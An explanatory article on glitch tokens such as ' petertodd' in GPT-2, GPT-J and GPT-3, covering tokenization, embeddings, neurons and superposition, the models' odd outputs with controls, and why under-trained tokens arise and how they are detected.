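# Can descriptions of individual neurons explain glitch tokens such as " petertodd"?

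## What are tokens, embeddings and neurons, and what makes a token a glitch token?

A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that makes the model behave strangely when it appears in a prompt. The model may fail to repeat the token, respond as if it were a different word, or produce text that seems unrelated to the request. *Glitch Tokens*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the web forum where much of the early research appeared, uses the best-known case, SolidGoldMagikarp, as its example. Another glitch token, " petertodd", which begins with a space, drew attention because OpenAI's GPT-3 models associated it with antagonists, entropy and powerful AI.

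In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write a short English description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of an older OpenAI model (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). GPT-2 XL has the same vocabulary as GPT-3, including " petertodd". Whether these descriptions can explain a glitch token depends on what neurons do with a token once it enters the model.

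### One token's path through GPT-2

GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Its one task is to predict the next piece of a text, called a token, from the tokens before it. Its designers chose the tokens by byte-pair encoding. The version in Radford, Wu and colleagues' *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) starts from the 256 possible values of a byte, which for plain English means single characters. It finds the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a sample of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and repeats. For example, "t" and "h" become "th", then "th" and "e" become "the". The 256 byte values, 50,000 merged units and a marker for the end of a document make a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. To split a new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges, in the order they were added, until no more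 fit.

Radford and colleagues blocked merges between different kinds of characters so that "dog" and "dog!" would not each take up a slot in the vocabulary. They made an exception for spaces, which is why so many tokens begin with a space.

" petertodd" is token number 37444, as Watkins notes in *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (2023). Tokens are numbered in the order of the merges, so the tokenizer added this one at roughly the 37,000th merge, before some 13,000 others. The string must have been fairly common in the tokenizer's sample. In *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, Watkins and Rumbelow (2023) trace it with near certainty to a cryptocurrency developer who uses it as a handle on GitHub and Reddit. (Watkins keeps the leading space and the quotation marks to distinguish the token from the man.) Small changes to the string can greatly change how it is tokenized. For example, " tertodd" has no token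 of its own, so the tokenizer splits it into " t" and "ertodd".

The model receives each token as a number, not as letters. That number selects one row, the token's embedding, from a table called the embedding matrix. In GPT-2 XL, this table has 50,257 rows of 1,600 numbers each. The rows start out random, and training gradually adjusts them to improve the model's predictions. Row 37444, the embedding of " petertodd", contains information about the token's spelling only if training put it there.

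The embedding then becomes the start of a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. GPT-2 XL has 48 blocks, each with two layers. An attention layer brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer (also known as an MLP layer) works on each position separately. Both read the stream and add their result back to it, so that the final vector is a plain sum:

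$$x_{\text{final}} = e + p + \sum_{\ell=1}^{48} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

Here $e$ is the embedding, $p$ is a vector for the token's position in the text, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the vectors that the attention and feed-forward layers of block $\ell$ add. The embedding stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative.

At the end, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into 50,257 scores, one for each possible next token, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. If one removes all 48 blocks and sends an embedding straight to the unembedding matrix, the model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", an example from Elhage and colleagues. This direct path remains in the full model as one term among many. If a token hardly occurs in the training text, the model has almost no data from which to learn such a pairing.

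GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, which is called tying the embeddings. GPT-J, an independent open model with GPT-2's vocabulary, has two separate matrices. This matters for rare tokens because every row of the output matrix affects the predictions at every training step, as Land and Bartolo (2024) point out in *Fishing for Magikarp*. In GPT-2, training therefore keeps adjusting row 37444 to make " petertodd" a less likely prediction, even when the token never appears in the text. In GPT-J, training can leave the token's input row almost unchanged.

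### What a neuron computes

The feed-forward layers consist of neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give the standard formula. For neuron $j$, with $\hat{x}$ the residual stream after normalisation,

$$\text{activation}_j = \sigma(w_{\text{in}}^j \cdot \hat{x} + b^j)$$

The dot product $w_{\text{in}}^j \cdot \hat{x}$ multiplies each of the neuron's 1,600 input weights by the matching entry of the stream and adds up the results. It is large when the stream points the same way as the weights. The bias $b^j$ shifts the threshold. The function $\sigma$ is GeLU, defined as $\sigma(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. An input of 3 gives very nearly 3, and an input of −3 gives very nearly 0. Normalisation rescales the stream beforehand, so the neuron responds mainly to the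 vector's direction rather than its length.

The activation then multiplies a second set of 1,600 numbers, the output weights $w_{\text{out}}^j$, and the layer adds the product to the stream. So one can describe a neuron's input side (what activates it) or its output side (what it adds to the stream), and a description of one need not reveal the other. On the input side, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that activates almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. On the output side, they found one that lowers the probability that the next token is a whole number between 1700 and 2050 (a year).

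A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. GPT-2 XL's stream has 1,600 dimensions, so each layer has 6,400 neurons, the figure *Neuropsychology of AI* (2024) also gives, and the 48 layers have 307,200 in total. Each neuron produces one activation at each position in the text, so there are 307,200 activations at the position of " petertodd" alone, most of them presumably close to zero.

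### Two concepts in one number

A single neuron often stands for more than one thing. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) works through the smallest possible case, in which two concepts are stored in a single number.

Suppose $x_1$ is 1 when a text is about cricket and 0 otherwise, and $x_2$ does the same for tax law. The network stores only $h = x_1 - x_2$. It recovers $x_1$ by replacing negative values of $h$ with zero, and $x_2$ by doing the same to $-h$. This gives the correct values for a text about only cricket, where $h = 1$, or only tax law, where $h = -1$. But a text about the taxation of cricketers gives $h = 0$, so the network recovers 0 for both $x_1$ and $x_2$ when both should be 1.

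Whether this scheme is worthwhile depends on how often the two concepts occur together. If each occurs independently in one text in a hundred, both occur in one text in ten thousand, so the scheme fails in only about one in 200 of the texts that contain at least one of them. The rarer the concepts, the more worthwhile the scheme is. If they are common, the network does better to keep the more important one and drop the other.

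In a larger network, a concept corresponds to a direction that runs across many neurons, at nearly a right angle to the directions for other concepts. Each neuron can therefore contribute to several directions. The output of a GeLU neuron cannot go far below zero, so this sharing tends to produce a polysemantic neuron, which fires for unrelated concepts such as cricket and tax law. Other neurons are then needed to tell the two apart. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks with artificial data, and they leave open how much of the detail carries over to real language models. There is little doubt, however, that many neurons in real language models are polysemantic.

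This complicates describing a neuron in one sentence. When OpenAI announced its descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, it acknowledged that a neuron might represent many distinct concepts, or a single concept that people have no word for.

### How the glitch tokens came to light

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins came across the tokens in January 2023 while working on a method for generating prompts that force a model to produce a chosen output. The method relies on related tokens having nearby embeddings. To see how far that held, they ran the embeddings through k-means clustering, an algorithm that sorts points into groups and gives each group a centre. Many of the groups made sense. They then looked up the token nearest each centre, expecting it to be typical of its group.

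Rumbelow and Watkins kept getting the same handful of odd strings, including " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". These strings usually didn't belong to the group whose centre they were nearest to. Many of them were unusually close to the centroid, the average of all the token embeddings, at least in GPT-J. Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed that the strings had unusually short embeddings, but this was wrong. They found little explanation on the web, so they asked ChatGPT about the strings. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute".

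They then asked a GPT-3 model, davinci-instruct-beta, to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, and it failed on a few thousand. They gave the failed tokens to ChatGPT in lists of fifty, which cut the number to 374, and sorted these by hand into about 133 "truly weird" tokens and 241 "merely confused" ones. The confused ones were mostly word endings that rarely stand alone. For example, ChatGPT repeated "ignty" as "sovereignty". " petertodd" was among the weird ones.

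### A behaviour and a cause

That sorting suggests a problem with the term "glitch token", which describes a behaviour that comes in degrees and depends on the test. "Under-trained token" describes a possible cause, which is that the token is in the vocabulary but was rare or absent in the text that trained the model. Land and Bartolo introduce glitch tokens as tokens nearly or entirely missing from training, but then switch to "under-trained", and they reserve "untrained" for tokens with clear signs of never having occurred in training. "Under-trained" better fits what they measure, because glitch tokens and under-trained tokens don't fully overlap.

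The newest definition, from *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), counts a token as a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By that standard, 22,026 tokens in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are glitch tokens, or 17.17% of the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 556 under-trained tokens, less than 0.5%, in Llama 3 8B, a close relative with a vocabulary of the same size. They tested only the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious embeddings, but a wider search would probably not close this fortyfold gap. When they tested nearly the whole vocabulary of another model, OLMo, the count rose only from 175 to 191. The difference in definition seems to account for most of the gap. A model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters, because it receives each token as a number.

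A token can also look under-trained without being hard for a model to produce. In GPT-2 XL, Land and Bartolo tested the 999 tokens whose embeddings looked most under-trained, and only 67 of them proved hard to produce. Results can also differ between models that share a vocabulary. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the confirmed cases in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

" petertodd" in GPT-3 was a glitch token by any definition, and very probably an under-trained one. It may have had some training, though, because Watkins and Rumbelow report that many completions mentioned Bitcoin, blockchains and online controversies. The token is unlikely to have acquired these associations without appearing in some text about the person it names. Tang and colleagues cite reports of glitch tokens in newer models too, namely GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

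### What a description of every neuron would have to deliver

Under-training plausibly explains why a model goes wrong on a token, but it explains less well why the model goes wrong in a particular way. Watkins concluded early on that machine learning theory might explain why token 37444 caused erratic behaviour, "but not why it caused this kind of erratic behaviour." Descriptions of neurons could help fill that gap because they are about content. If " petertodd" strongly activated neurons with descriptions like "villains in fiction" or "decay and collapse", that would begin to explain the behaviour.

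Could written descriptions of every neuron let us predict, or at least understand, what a model does with a glitch token? Prediction is harder, because we would have to work out from the descriptions, before running the model, which neurons the token activates and how they then affect the output. To understand the behavior, we could run the model first and then read the descriptions of the neurons with the highest activations.

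The neuron descriptions cover GPT-2 XL, but the outputs that made " petertodd" famous came from GPT-3, which has the same list of tokens but its own embeddings and neurons. Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models that differed only in the random numbers from which training began, and found that just 1–5% of neurons had a counterpart that consistently activated on the same inputs. A neuron-by-neuron account of GPT-2 XL is therefore unlikely to apply directly to GPT-3. It could still show whether this kind of explanation works at all, and anyone can download and inspect GPT-2 XL.

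## What did the models do when given " petertodd"?

The results depended heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt. Most of the evidence comes from *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, in which Watkins compares three versions of GPT-3. OpenAI trained the base model, davinci, only to predict text. It tuned davinci-instruct-beta to follow instructions, and trained text-davinci-003 further on human judgements of its answers, which made that model polite and inoffensive.

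Watkins typically ran a prompt 250 times at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each next token. At 0 it should always pick the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely tokens more often.

### Villains in davinci-instruct-beta

*SolidGoldMagikarp II* lists the twelve polite templates that Rumbelow and Watkins used to ask the model to repeat a token. The first striking output came when Watkins then tried a blunter version, "Please repeat the string ' petertodd' back to me immediately!", at temperature 0. The model replied, with hyphens between the letters, "NOTHING IS FAIR IN THIS WORLD OF MADNESS!" The blunter wording produced nothing remarkable for the other glitch tokens.

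In *′ petertodd’’s last stand* (2024), Watkins explains that that sentence was one of two outputs that came up about equally often. The other was a capital N followed by an endless run of lowercase n's. With glitch tokens, the top candidates for the next token were often so close in probability that tiny numerical differences could decide between them, even at temperature 0.

By late 2023 the same prompt still produced "NOTHING IS FAIR", but the model then fell into a loop. Watkins looked at the five highest-scoring candidates at each step. After the R of "FAIR", E had 27% of their combined probability and I had 26%. Later, the D of "MADNESS" ranked third, behind K and N. Watkins could recover the original sentence only by choosing a lower-ranked letter at several points. The opening was therefore fairly stable, but the model could easily have produced many other endings.

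Watkins took the change as a sign that OpenAI had retrained the model during 2023. A reader, Martin Fell, suggested that new hardware or software might explain it instead. That fits the near-ties well, but rounding differences alone would hardly explain what happened to another glitch token, a string of question marks and hyphens. In early 2023 the model answered this string with an insult every time, but by December it repeated the string correctly in about 97% of runs.

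With other prompts, the model answered as if they contained a different word in place of " petertodd", which Watkins calls transposition. When Watkins asked "What can you tell me about the string ' petertodd'?", the substitutes were mostly words beginning with N, such as "nanometre" and "neutrino", and had no common theme. The more casual "So what's the deal with ' petertodd'?" produced substitutes that did share a theme, most commonly "tyrant", "antagonist", "entitlement" and "neoliberalism".

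Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta 250 times which character from the Bible was most closely related to " petertodd". The most common answer was Satan (75), followed by Judas Iscariot (22). The Devil, Lucifer and the Antichrist added another 37, so these five names made up just over half of the answers. He asked the same question about other works, and the top answers were Sauron for *The Lord of the Rings* (78), Voldemort for *Harry Potter* (89), Iago for Shakespeare (78) and Darth Sidious for *Star Wars* (93). The highest count was 151 for The Master, the hero's arch-enemy in *Doctor Who*. Watkins suggests that this is because *Doctor Who*, unlike most of the others, has one clear hero and one clear enemy. For comic books, the top answer was Ultron, a robot villain, with 53 (though the listed counts there add up to 273, not 250).

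Not every list fits the pattern. The top answer for Greek mythology was Prometheus (60), who stole fire for humanity, far ahead of Hades (13). Among Hindu deities, Shiva the destroyer (58) was only slightly ahead of Vishnu the preserver (48) and Brahma the creator (41), a gap that could easily be due to chance.

A bigger weakness is that Watkins doesn't report how often the same questions drew villains when they contained another name. Villains are memorable, and a model might pick them for any odd string. However, text-davinci-003 gave quite different answers to similar questions: the priest Melchizedek for the Bible, Prospero for Shakespeare and the android Data for *Star Trek*. So the questions don't force a villainous answer, at least in that model.

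Longer outputs had a similar tone. Most of the poems that davinci-instruct-beta wrote about " petertodd" were bleak, with themes of hatred, decay, despair and the end of the world. A much smaller share were warm, and some were about cryptocurrency. When Watkins gave the model the opening "This is the tale of petertodd and", the most common theme was a quest to conquer, rule or destroy the world, which appeared in almost 20% of 250 completions.

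### The base model and selected examples

The base model, davinci, produced some of the most disturbing text, including animal stories full of cruelty and death. These outputs are also some of the hardest to interpret. In one case, davinci described " petertodd" as "a self-modifying loop" and as nearly impossible to push into anything. When Watkins pasted those lines into a new prompt, it reliably produced long, malevolent monologues. But Watkins had picked that description because it was striking, so the monologues reflect it as well as the token. Other prompts introduced " petertodd" as a deity or an entity. With a more neutral opening at temperature 0, the same model told a story in which " petertodd" was saving the world.

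The evidence for a link with entropy also consists of selected examples. Watkins concludes that davinci and davinci-instruct-beta strongly associated the token with entropy, and lists about eight kinds of output in support. For example, when prompts asked " petertodd" about its tentacles, davinci often responded with names such as "entropius". Watkins doesn't count how often entropy came up across a fixed set of runs, or compare " petertodd" with other tokens in this respect. The association may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the link with villains.

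### Changes of subject in text-davinci-003

The later model mostly avoided the subject. Watkins gave it a conversation in which a person asks a friendly AI assistant for a poem about " petertodd", and the assistant's reply begins "Sure, here is a poem about". The model then had to name the subject and write the poem.

In 2,000 runs, 1,042 poems (52%) mentioned " Leilan", a glitch token that is also the name of a character in the Japanese mobile game *Puzzle & Dragons*. Another 488 mentioned " Pyrrha", 485 (24%) mentioned " Skydragon" and 168 mentioned " Tsukuyomi", all of them unusual tokens from games, animation or myth. Some poems mentioned more than one. Only twelve (0.6%) mentioned " petertodd", though Watkins gives the figure as 6%.

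Shortly before OpenAI withdrew the model, Watkins ran a broader test, described in *′ petertodd’’s last stand*. It combined 96 ways of phrasing the request with 48 kinds of text, from psalms to customer complaints, giving 4,608 prompts. For each prompt, Watkins recorded the model's five most likely choices for the first token of the subject. " Skydragon" and " Leilan" were now almost level, with average shares of 0.222 and 0.217 of the probability among those five, and " Pyrrha" had 0.110. " Leilan" had been so far ahead in the earlier count partly because poems announced as being about " Skydragon" sometimes turned out to be about " Leilan".

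The replacement also depended on the request. A beautiful psalm was typically about " Leilan", but a warning requested as part of an evil plan was about Ultron. When Watkins casually asked for poems about made-up names, the model wrote conventional verse about those names, so it didn't change the subject merely because a name was unfamiliar. But many other glitch tokens could cause similar substitutions.

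Watkins also had the models complete the phrase "petertodd is the archetype of" at temperature 0. The two older models gave "the anti-hero", but text-davinci-003 gave "the hero". Watkins attributes the reversal to text-davinci-003's training on human judgements, which would have discouraged hostile answers. This is plausible and fits the milder characters that text-davinci-003 produced. But the comparison uses only each model's most likely answer, so it doesn't show how close "hero" and "anti-hero" were in probability.

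### Goddesses and " Leilan"

All three models treated " Leilan" more consistently. When Watkins had them complete "Leilan is the archetype of" 500 times each, the word "goddess" appeared in 93% of completions from text-davinci-003, 67% from davinci-instruct-beta and 43% from davinci, although no traditional mythology has a goddess called Leilan. The details varied much more, with Mesopotamia coming up in 87% of the completions from text-davinci-003 but in only 1% and 6% of those from the other two.

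Watkins came to see the two tokens as opposites. Stories that named both often described twin gods of light and darkness, though text-davinci-003 tended to make them allies. It is hard to know how much of this comes from the tokens, because a story with two named characters needs some relationship between them, and opposition is an obvious choice.

Other glitch tokens also led to mythological associations. A reader's comment under *SolidGoldMagikarp II* describes asking text-davinci-003 for words associated with every glitch token then known. For " Skydragon" and " attRot", the model also gave words related to mythology or particular gods.

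### What the controls rule out

The best evidence that " petertodd" had its own associations comes from how often completions mentioned AI. In *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, Watkins asked text-davinci-003 three questions about " petertodd", then repeated them with two other names. The first, "petertogg", looks similar but has no token of its own. The second, " gmaxwell", is a glitch token from the username of another Bitcoin developer, Greg Maxwell. The table gives the share of completions that mentioned AI, except that the " petertodd" figure in the first row counts only those that described it as a powerful AI system.

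| Question | " petertodd" | "petertogg" | " gmaxwell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell me something reassuring about … | about 15% | 0% | 0% |
| What do you get when you cross … with language? | about 35% | about 4% | 6% |
| What do you get if you allowed … to steer human civilisation? | almost 60% | about 4% | about 4% |

In the last row, almost a quarter of the " petertodd" completions also mentioned Ultron, and none of the control completions did.

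Chance can't explain gaps this large. For a share $p$ measured over $n$ runs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 250 runs, Watkins's usual number, a share of 35% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the true rate is very likely between 29% and 41%, far above 4% or 6%.

The controls also rule out some simple explanations. If the questions alone led the model to talk about AI, it should have done so with "petertogg" too. A resemblance to the name Peter Todd isn't enough, because "petertogg" shares most of the letters. A general link between Bitcoin and technology isn't enough either, and neither is being a glitch token, because " gmaxwell" comes from the same online community and is also a glitch token.

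But " gmaxwell" is only one of more than a hundred glitch tokens, and another might have behaved more like " petertodd". The results for " Leilan" give some reason to think so. When Watkins asked text-davinci-003 what kind of technology it associated with " Leilan", 62% of 250 completions mentioned AI. That question is more leading than the three in the table, so this figure isn't directly comparable with those. In davinci-instruct-beta, only 3.2% mentioned AI or robotics.

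The choice of questions also matters, because "language" and "steer human civilisation" both hint at AI, and a hint may have more effect when the name in the prompt means little to the model. The "petertogg" control doesn't fully rule this out, because its ordinary tokens may suggest a person's name. Watkins also tried many prompts and wrote up the interesting ones. The difference between " petertodd" and the controls on these three questions still stands, but it's hard to say how often the association would appear across a random sample of questions. A fairer test would have fixed the questions in advance and run them on every glitch token.

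### GPT-2 and GPT-J

The open models' responses were much less dramatic. GPT-2 and GPT-J hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so asking them to repeat a string was a poor test of whether they could. Rumbelow and Watkins instead showed them three examples of a string followed by a copy of itself ("Turntable", " expectation" and "215") and then a fourth string to copy. They tested 85 anomalous tokens and, for comparison, 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

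| Model | Anomalous tokens copied | Words copied | Nonsense strings copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The nonsense strings are the more useful comparison. GPT-J had probably never seen most of them, but it copied them all because the tokenizer splits such strings into familiar pieces. Its trouble with the anomalous tokens therefore came from the tokens themselves, not from the strangeness of the text.

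GPT-2 XL, the model whose neurons have written descriptions, did far better than GPT-J, even though GPT-J is much larger. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that the position of the embeddings was involved, because the anomalous tokens are far from the centroid in GPT-2 XL but close to it in the other two models. They report only totals, so we can't tell whether GPT-2 XL could copy " petertodd".

When Rumbelow and Watkins tried their original requests on these models anyway, the answers were mostly bland apologies and evasions. GPT-2 XL occasionally produced claims to be the most powerful being in the world, a god, or a dragon. These claims came from trials with the whole set of anomalous tokens, so they were not necessarily responses to " petertodd". The output for tokens a model couldn't handle seems to have differed from model to model. Roughly 15% of many thousands of davinci-instruct-beta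 completions contained the fragment "newcom", which neither GPT-2 nor GPT-J produced in this way.

Fell found that GPT-2 "seems to pretty well understand" that " petertodd" refers to a cryptocurrency figure, which disappointed him because he had hoped to study the glitch from the inside. Another reader, commenting on *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, searched automatically for prompts that would make GPT-2 produce " petertodd" as the next token. The continuations read like chat and email between Bitcoin developers. Some of the prompts contained "maxwell" or " gmaxwell", which would steer the model towards Bitcoin, but after one prompt that contained neither, GPT-2 produced the address petertodd.org and an email header. These observations are informal and come without counts, but both suggest that GPT-2 associates " petertodd" with cryptocurrency.

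Watkins remarked in 2023 that GPT-J didn't seem to share GPT-3's associations with " petertodd", and that the tokens with the nearest embeddings were all fairly innocuous. *Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J* later complicated this a little. It ran three prompts about what the two "archetypes" represent 250 times each on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and used three chatbots to summarise the results. GPT-2 XL described " petertodd" as an ordinary, worldly and stubborn man, and sometimes as a villain. GPT-J more often described a capable technical expert or leader. When the models listed twenty words associated with "petertodd", more of the hostile and disturbing associations appeared, along with some that clearly came from the Bitcoin developer.

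This is weak evidence for a shared dark meaning. The word "archetype" encourages mythological answers, and one prompt's request for what " Leilan" and " petertodd" represent "respectively" encourages a contrast. The experiment had no control name. The chatbots' summaries also disagreed about basic points, such as whether the opposition between the two tokens was starkest in GPT-J or GPT-2 XL. The test does suggest that the hostile associations were present in the smaller models, but much fainter than in GPT-3.

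### The end of access

ChatGPT was the first model to lose the glitch. In early February 2023 it would stall when asked to repeat " petertodd", and Watkins found its poems about the token almost mystical. Around 14 February it began to repeat the old glitch tokens without difficulty, and when asked for a poem about " petertodd" it now wrote cheerful verse praising the Bitcoin developer.

Watkins at first took this for a patch, but now thinks OpenAI had switched ChatGPT to a model with a new vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. The new tokenizer split " petertodd" into " pet", "erto" and "dd", all of which the model could handle. If so, the switch accidentally tested the effect of dividing the same letters differently, and the model then connected them to the real person. The test was imperfect because the underlying model may have changed at the same time. One of the old glitch tokens, " davidjl",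 remained in the new vocabulary and still caused trouble in GPT-4.

OpenAI retired all the GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024. In the weeks before, Watkins had collected 600 simulated interviews with " Leilan", with GPT-4 usually asking the questions. The opening text already described " Leilan" as a figure linked with goddesses and compassion, so the interviews can't show that the token alone produced this character. Soon after the shutdown, Watkins ran the same code on GPT-3.5 models, which split the name into different tokens, and found that the character "noticeably disintegrated". Watkins's saved completions are still available to recount, but OpenAI had not released GPT-3's embeddings, and outside researchers can no longer run new prompts or controls on the GPT-3 models.

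## Why do some tokens end up under-trained, and how can they be detected?

Developers choose a model's vocabulary before they train the model, and they often use different text for each step. A string can be common enough in the first text to get its own token but hardly appear in the second. This mismatch is the standard explanation for glitch tokens, and *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) gives it as the underlying mechanism. However, some tokens are rare for a simpler reason.

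### Where the strings came from

Many of GPT-2's odd tokens come from text that few people would choose to read. On the Reddit forum r/counting, people count upwards by posting one number at a time, and the most active members have posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times. " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and " Smartstocks" are all usernames from its leaderboard. Willison noted in June 2023 that " davidjl" might come from the user davidjl123, who had 163,477 posts there. These names would appear very often in raw Reddit threads but hardly ever in a collection of readable web pages.

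Other strings come from games, code and web pages. " Skydragon", like " Leilan", is a character in *Puzzle & Dragons*. " attRot" is a variable from the spaceflight game *Kerbal Space Program*, and "natureconservancy" probably comes from copies of a charity's website. " TPPStreamerBot" was a program that reposted a game streamer's chat messages to Reddit.

OpenAI has not published the sample from which it built GPT-2's vocabulary, so these origins are mostly inferred from the strings themselves. For StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, the sample is public, so Land and Bartolo could trace some tokens to single files. One document contained a long run of mock Latin without spaces, repeated many times, which was enough to produce several tokens. A list of Wordle solutions produced tokens in Swiss German.

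The token " petertodd" most likely comes from online arguments about Bitcoin. Greg Maxwell, the developer to whom the token " gmaxwell" refers, has suggested, only as a wild guess, that the tokenizer's sample included Reddit comments attacking him and Todd, and that someone later filtered such comments out of the training text.

### Fragments of longer tokens

A token can also be rare when the tokenizer's training text matches the model's perfectly. Byte-pair encoding keeps every intermediate piece in the vocabulary, even after later merges have made the piece nearly useless. GPT-2's vocabulary contains " practition" as well as " practitioner" and " practitioners". When either full word occurs, the tokenizer uses the token for the whole word, so the model almost never receives " practition" by itself.

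In 2024, a LessWrong contributor searched OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training text, for each token on Watkins and Rumbelow's list. " practition" appeared only 13 times, mostly in misspellings and in the word "practitioning". Token numbers gave another clue, since " TheNitrome" is number 42089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42090. The tokenizer therefore created the longer token immediately after the shorter one, so the longer string must have been almost as common. This means that " TheNitrome" hardly ever occurred without "Fan" after it.

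The same contributor doubts that OpenAI excluded most glitch tokens from training. At least one of them, a 64-character run of garbled accented letters, occurs 9,468 times in OpenWebText, always on pages from archive.org. This is a fair objection to the strongest version of the mismatch explanation, in which these strings never appeared in the training data. But OpenWebText only approximates GPT-2's training text, and it is weak evidence about GPT-3's. A model also learns much less from thousands of occurrences on a few junk pages than from the same number spread over ordinary prose.

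The fragment explanation works less well for " petertodd", because that token is not part of any longer token in the vocabulary. Rumbelow and Watkins also list "ertodd", a fragment of " petertodd", as anomalous.

### What training does to an unseen token

Suppose that a token never occurs in the training text. Its row in the unembedding matrix still changes, and simple calculus shows how. If $h$ is the model's final vector at some position (after normalisation) and $u_v$ is the row of token $v$, that token's score is the dot product $u_v \cdot h$ and its probability is

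$$p_v = \frac{e^{u_v \cdot h}}{\sum_w e^{u_w \cdot h}}$$

Training reduces the loss $L = -\log p_t$, where $t$ is the token that actually comes next. The gradient of the loss with respect to row $u_v$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_v} = (p_v - y_v)\,h$$

where $y_v$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Each training step moves a row a little way against its gradient. The correct token's row therefore moves towards $h$. Every other row moves away from $h$, by an amount proportional to the probability that the model gave that token.

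An ordinary token gets pushes in both directions, and they roughly balance once the model predicts the token about as often as it occurs. For an unseen token, every push is away from $h$. After many steps $s$ of size $\eta$, its row is

$$u_v^{\text{end}} = u_v^{\text{start}} - \eta \sum_s p_v(s)\,h(s)$$

At the start of training, every token has a probability of roughly 1 in 50,257, so all unseen tokens receive nearly the same pushes. The model's output vectors have a part in common, so these pushes add up rather than mostly canceling, as they would if the vectors pointed in random directions. As Land and Bartolo explain, unseen tokens move away from the model's average output vector and end up pointing in a similar direction. The push weakens during training as the tokens' probabilities fall, since lowering a token's score by 10 divides its probability by about 22,000.

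Most developers use Adam instead of plain gradient descent, which complicates the calculation. Adam divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size, plus a small constant. This largely cancels the factor $p_v$, so even a tiny gradient can produce a step of normal size. For rarely seen tokens, however, the estimate is close to the floor set by the constant, according to *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026), so the cancellation is only partial. Unseen tokens should still move together, because their gradients are nearly proportional to one another, but we can no longer use the formula to calculate how far.

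Because GPT-2 uses the same embeddings for input and output, these training updates also change the vector the model receives when a prompt contains an unseen token. That vector has nothing to do with the token's meaning. Completely unseen tokens in GPT-2 XL should therefore have similar embeddings and activate many of the same neurons, at least in the early layers. If a neuron responds to " petertodd" but not to other rare tokens, the cause must be either some training on that token or the random initialization of its embedding.

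In GPT-J's separate input matrix, a row gets a gradient only when its token appears in the text. An unseen token's input row would keep its random starting value but for weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights by a small fraction at every step. With step size $\eta$ and decay rate $\lambda$, the row after $T$ steps is

$$e_v^{\text{end}} = (1 - \eta\lambda)^T\, e_v^{\text{start}}$$

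If $\eta\lambda$ were 0.00001, for example, 300,000 steps would shrink the row to about 5% of its original length.

### Distances from the centroid

Rumbelow and Watkins measured the distance from each token's embedding to the centroid in three models. The table compares the average token's distance with those of about twenty tokens at the extreme of the range where the anomalous tokens cluster.

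| Model | Input and output matrix | Distance of the anomalous group | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Separate | 0.062–0.064 (closest) | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 small | Shared | 1.53–1.54 (closest) | 3.39 |
| GPT-2 XL | Shared | 3.32–3.34 (farthest) | 1.84 |

The GPT-J figures fit the theory well. If the untouched rows started small, or weight decay shrank them nearly to zero, they would all lie near the origin and so at nearly the same distance from the centroid. Land and Bartolo later found " SolidGoldMagikarp", " attRot" and many others in GPT-J by looking for short embeddings, so Rumbelow and Watkins's abandoned guess about embedding length seems to have been right for that model.

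The GPT-2 figures fit only in part. In both models, the anomalous tokens' distances from the centroid differ by less than 1%, as one would expect if training had pushed all these tokens to the same region. But that region is unusually close to the centroid in GPT-2 small, while in GPT-2 XL it is as far from the centroid as any token is. The tokens nearest the centroid of GPT-2 XL are common ones such as " It", " That" and " There".

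The gradient argument can't settle this, because it only concerns where the unseen tokens go, and the centroid depends almost entirely on the other 50,000 or so tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that the models began with different random embeddings. Another possibility is that ordinary embeddings also drift in a common direction during training, which Land and Bartolo discuss for Google's Gemma models. Unseen tokens might have moved about as far in that direction as ordinary ones in the small model, and farther in the large one. Copies of the models saved partway through training would help decide between these explanations, and Rumbelow and Watkins named them as the obvious next thing to study.

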